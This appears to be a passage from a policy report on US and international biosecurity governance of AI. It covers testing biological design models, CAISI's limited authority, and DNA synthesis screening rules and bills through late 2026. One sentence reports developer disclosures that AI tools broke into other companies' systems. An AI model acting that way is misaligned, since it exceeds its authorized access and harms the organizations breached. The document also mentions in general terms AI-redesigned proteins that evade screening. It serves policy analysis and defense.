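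The usual tests for chatbots work poorly on these models. Many question-and-answer tests are useless because a protein model doesn't answer in sentences. Uplift trials need a comparison group, and it is unclear who or what that would be for a tool that only specialists use. These trials also measure access to existing knowledge rather than the ability to produce something new.

Red teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful, has a more serious problem. Experts testing a chatbot usually recover information that somebody already has, but with a biological model they might create a dangerous design that did not exist before, and then have to keep it secret. Checking whether the design works could also be dangerous. If government scientists did the work, other countries might mistake it for a weapons program. The Center therefore wanted red teams to focus on testing whether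 safeguards hold.

The Center instead proposed reusing tests that developers already run. Biologists measure how well a model predicts the effects of mutations by comparing its predictions with laboratory results, and ProteinGym, a public collection, holds 217 sets of these results. The Center proposed turning the sets that concern viruses into a standard safety test. ESM3's developers had used such tests to check the effect of leaving out viral data, and the version without that data kept most of its ability on other proteins.

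This would be cheap, and developers already have a reason to do well on the tests. But a high score can be both good and worrying. A model that predicts which virus variants will escape a vaccine is useful to vaccine designers for the same reason that it is dangerous, so somebody still has to decide who may use it. A test suite cannot settle such decisions, and the Center recognized the problem and called for a process to make them.

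Biological models are also hard to test because so many developers make them. A few large companies make the leading language models, but universities and firms of all sizes have released hundreds of biological models, perhaps thousands. Many of these developers have little money or expertise for safety tests, and some may prefer not to learn that their model is dangerous. The most dangerous models may not be the largest. The Center concluded that the government could not test all the models, and it suggested using outside evaluators, with extra grant money so that academics could pay for them.

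It even doubted that testing before release could work as a general strategy for biological models. One alternative was for experts and funders to review a risky model before anyone built it, much as institutions review dangerous experiments. But reviewers would have to guess what the model would be able to do.

### What Pannu asked Congress for

On August 6, 2025 the Center published a guide to the biosecurity measures in the AI Action Plan. The plan was not binding, so Congress would still have to create any legal authority.

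At the December hearing, Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI define the narrow group of biological AI models that could endanger society. She wanted CAISI to have enough staff to review the definition at least every six months, and more often if the technology moved faster. She also asked for the authority and money to develop tests of these models, including tests for use before release. If a model turned out to have a dangerous capability, the result should trigger a standard response, such as keeping its code and weights private. (The weights are the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run the model.)

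Authority to write a definition and design a test would not by itself require developers to submit their models to the government. Pannu suggested that some future models, such as general tools for designing working viruses, might warrant formal requirements, but Congress or an agency would have to impose them.

For language models, she mainly asked for resources. She praised CAISI's work with frontier developers and asked Congress to pay for close tracking of language models, agents and laboratory robots. She testified that the best language models of December 2025 beat most human experts on a set of tasks that included operating robotic laboratory equipment. She said that biological models had significant limitations, but that developers often released new ones without even basic safety checks.

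Pannu testified in a personal capacity, though her requests closely followed the Center's earlier advice. In 2024 the Center had offered NIST its own list of capabilities. The most important change a year later was that Pannu wanted a government body to write an official list and keep revising it, which would give developers a clearer standard and leave the Center with less control over the contents.

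### Voluntary testing or legal authority

Voluntary testing has some advantages. The US and British institutes were able to test two leading models in 2024 without waiting for a law. Testing methods are also changing quickly, so a test written into a statute could be out of date before any company took it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the best ways to measure misuse as still in flux in its second draft.

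Developers and governments also have reason to cooperate because each has information the other needs. Developers know how their models work, while officials know things about weapons and attackers that they can't publish. A company may share more with a government partner than with a regulator that could penalize it. Biotechnology companies also worry that an outside test could expose valuable designs.

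The Center accepted much of this. It did not want evaluators to publish dangerous details, and it favored showing the full methods to trusted outside experts and a partial account to the public. But it objected that developers who test voluntarily can stop at any time, and that many developers of biological models have little reason to start, because safety tests cost money and may bring bad publicity. The Center suggested that regulation or a condition on research grants could give them a reason.

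The case for mandatory testing is stronger for biological models than for the big chatbots. Frontier developers already test for biological risks, and they have reputations and government relationships to protect. A small laboratory may have neither the money nor the incentive to test. But small laboratories are the hardest developers for a regulator to supervise, so the Center's plan depends on CAISI defining the covered models narrowly enough to exempt most of them, which nobody has yet shown it can do.

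### CAISI's powers in December 2026

A June 2026 White House executive order set up a process for testing models before release, but the tests are for hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies write classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners.

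The administration settled the details of the voluntary tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). It had not published them by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors. Tests for biological risk would also be secret and lack an outside check. Showing the methods to trusted experts, as the Center suggests, would be one way to deal with this.

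CAISI has become weaker. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November that the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hoped the connection would bring more attention and money.

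OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one large developer agrees with Pannu that it needs more resources. But as of December 2026, CAISI can test a model for biological risks only if the developer agrees, and Congress has not given it the authority over biological AI models that Pannu requested a year earlier. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

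## Shared campaigns: NTI, the Bipartisan Commission and DNA synthesis screening

In April 2024, more than a year before Pannu's testimony, the Center, NTI | bio, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University sent joint advice to NSCEB in which they asked for mandatory tests of AI models. NSCEB was then preparing its recommendations to Congress. Melissa Hopkins of the Center was the corresponding author, and Inglesby and Pannu were two of her three co-authors, so the Center probably led the drafting.

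In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked the NSCEB to prioritize the two pandemic harms named on the Center's AI page. They proposed requiring developers to test highly capable models for pandemic-level risks before release, with a federal agency auditing the tests. They also proposed requiring every DNA provider to screen its orders and customers, and every buyer to use a provider that does so.

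They also disagreed with parts of NSCEB's draft, which had suggested standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms. Hopkins and her co-authors replied that review should come before anyone funds or starts the work, because collaborators have already shared dangerous information by the time of publication. They supported NSCEB's idea of a national network of cloud laboratories, where scientists run experiments remotely, as long as rules for checking users and logging experiments were in place by the time it opened.

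The four organizations' joint advice matches NSCEB's final report of April 2025 most clearly on screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the report among federal actions on screening and mentions its recommendations on the subject. NSCEB had already said in December 2023, four months before the joint advice, that it would look at ways to codify screening practices, so the advice may have encouraged NSCEB but did not introduce the idea. NSCEB emphasized producing data more than the data controls the four organizations wanted. Their request for mandatory model tests has not led to a law.

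### NTI's international approach

Most of NTI | bio's own work on AI is international. Its AIxBio Global Forum first met in 2024 and brings together more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, they include people from Google DeepMind, RAND, Tianjin University and institutions in India and Singapore.

In July 2025 Inglesby signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), along with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. The signatories warned that AI could help less capable attackers and make the worst attacks worse, possibly within a few years. They called for governance and technical guardrails but named no particular rule for governments to adopt, which probably made it easier for Chinese and American experts to sign the same text.

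The Forum's newer working group is more technical. NTI | bio started it in 2026 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, for people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test the biological capabilities of AI models. Their results for the same model can appear to conflict because, for example, one evaluator may have set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and another to "max", and reports do not always mention the setting.

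According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group plans a shared reporting template and common terms for what each kind of test can establish, so that readers do not mistake a test of a model's abilities for a measurement of uplift.

Participation is voluntary and by invitation. Members may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts, unpublished results or ways around safeguards. The group will not test or certify models. These limits probably allow Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they also exclude the unpublished results that would reveal most about the newest models.

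The Center has concentrated on US agencies and Congress, which can make rules that bind people who would never join a working group. But US rules have limited reach abroad, and a new president can cancel an executive order.

The two organizations' work overlaps. NTI | bio sent the White House its priorities for the AI Action Plan in 2025, and the joint advice to NSCEB called for an international forum that included countries outside the "Five Eyes" group of English-speaking allies. The Center's researchers have since expected more from trade than from diplomacy, at least for DNA screening. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers will adopt US rules to sell to US customers.

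### The Commission's investment plan

The Commission held a meeting on AI and biological weapons in Washington on June 4, 2026. The agenda in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) listed speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and NTI, including Jake Jordan and Allison Berke, but nobody from the Center. More speakers were due to be added, so the Center may have taken part. Even if it did not, that would be weak evidence of distance between the two groups, since Pannu had helped draft the Commission's *Apollo Program for Biodefense*.

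In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority of that program. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasure development. It also calls for forensic tools that can tell natural sequences from AI-generated ones, and secure facilities for testing models before release.

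As evidence of the threat, the commissioners cite controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a frontier model. Like RAND's exercise, these trials evaluated plans and not laboratory work.

The commissioners point out that no federal rule requires developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. They mainly propose funding the capacity to evaluate these risks, while the Center has asked for legal authority over a narrow group of models. The proposals are compatible, because CAISI could not enforce a testing rule without good tests and enough staff. Congress may find funding easier to support because it imposes no duties on companies, but with funding alone, developers could still skip the tests.

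The notes to the Commission's paper cite an open letter on DNA synthesis screening that Inglesby had signed the month before, but no publication by the Center's staff.

### How DNA synthesis screening works

These organizations agree more on screening than on any other measure. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and most screening software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, the company selling the DNA reviews the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or report it. Supporters consider screening a good point to intervene because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material.

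The idea of screening DNA synthesis orders is much older than current AI models. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with scientists who made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Four years later, a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name. Some companies were already screening voluntarily, and five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009.

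In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that followed them. None of the groups in the recent campaign originated this condition, which the government adopted only in 2024.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The White House issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on April 29, 2024, under the 2023 executive order on AI. Recipients of federal life science funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers would at first screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The minimum would fall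 to 50 in October 2026.

By July 2023, the Center had publicly asked for mandatory screening, judging by its statements that Hopkins and colleagues cite. That was three months before the executive order, so the Center could have influenced the order, but many other organizations were making the same request.

In August 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published materials to help suppliers follow the rules, including a compliance table, a list of six key actions and a sample form for attesting that they had done so. These are available in its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

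It also asked Congress to extend the framework to all buyers. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brief for Congress, estimated that 75% of US life science research is federally funded and described the rest as a "25% risk gap". That percentage is a misleading measure of the gap. The framework would cover most researchers, but a person planning an attack does not need a federal grant and could look for a supplier that did not screen.

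In May 2025, after revoking the 2023 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also sought to extend screening to research without federal funding. Officials missed the deadline by 15 months. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a new framework existed.

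Supporters of screening were by then appealing to Congress in an open letter, which GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* dates to the evening of June 3, 2026. Inglesby signed it, as did NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the campaign's organizers were two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, rather than the Center.

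*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that the evidence on AI's present biological dangers is "genuinely mixed". Its signatories, who include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, argue that screening makes sense whatever one thinks about AI.

The new duties would fall mainly on DNA companies, so the AI developers gave up little by signing. The signatures of executives from Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, are more telling. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, since they compete with others that save money by not screening.

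The White House finally issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a system that is stricter than the 2024 framework and is due to take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorized. Researchers can lose their funding over violations and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The Senate bill in the last column of the table would cover the whole US market.

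| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life science funding | Recipients of federal life science funding | All providers selling to US customers |
| How officials check | Mainly suppliers' own attestations | NIST verifies tools and tests suppliers | Audits and adversarial tests |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | Taking effect in stages | Not passed |

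The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall, a researcher at the Center, as saying that the machine requirements apply only to new equipment. She said the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines, and noted that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

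### What screening can miss

AI may help people get around the databases. The Commission cites a 2025 study in which researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed them. The companies have since improved their programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four updated programs. Two reliably detected AI-redesigned fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. These results weaken the case for calling screening obsolete, but the tests covered known methods of evasion, and Horvitz still considers new approaches urgent.

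One new approach is watermarking. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could help suppliers recognize designs from cooperating developers, but an attacker could choose a model that doesn't add one.

A buyer might also spread purchases among suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who signed the letter, raised this concern about the November policy's 50-nucleotide minimum. The signatories' main reply was recordkeeping, which would let investigators trace material even if no order had raised an alarm. The risk of being traced may deter some people but would do less to stop an attacker who did not care about getting caught.

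Foreign suppliers are harder to deal with. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it.

Mehta and Hopkins respond that US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Suppliers would have to follow US rules to sell to them, so a law covering the whole market might reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That is a strong argument for a US law, but the other half would still depend on the kind of diplomacy that NTI | bio does. The European Union is considering mandatory rules, while Britain's guidance is voluntary.

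Supporters expect screening to work alongside other safeguards, so these limits don't make it useless. Wormuth called for layered defenses that also manage access at earlier stages of research. The Commission's July paper also includes adaptive screening among its investments, even though the commissioners consider traditional screening increasingly insufficient.

### The bill in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the bill would exempt products that are clearly not hazardous.

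Mehta and Hopkins welcomed the bill as the most promising development in Congress. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation said he hoped the open letter would help it pass. NTI | bio wants Congress to combine the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. The letter's signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill, so signing it did not mean endorsing every provision in S. 3741.

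Opponents worry about cost and about rules that favor large companies. *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Hovde, Weathers and Franz, who wrote the paper, expect similar results in the United States, but such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one. Two of the three also work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Mehta and Hopkins take the worry about large companies seriously, and suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services so that small suppliers would not have to build their own systems.

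The bill would cover private buyers, as the Center requested in its 2025 brief. It is hard to credit the Center in particular, because Executive Order 14292 had the same aim and Mehta and Hopkins say the bill is meant to align with that order. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, including reports, letters and proposed bills, but none is a statute.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill was introduced on August 31, 2026, and then went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill had passed by December, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it acts first. NTI | bio is now aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.
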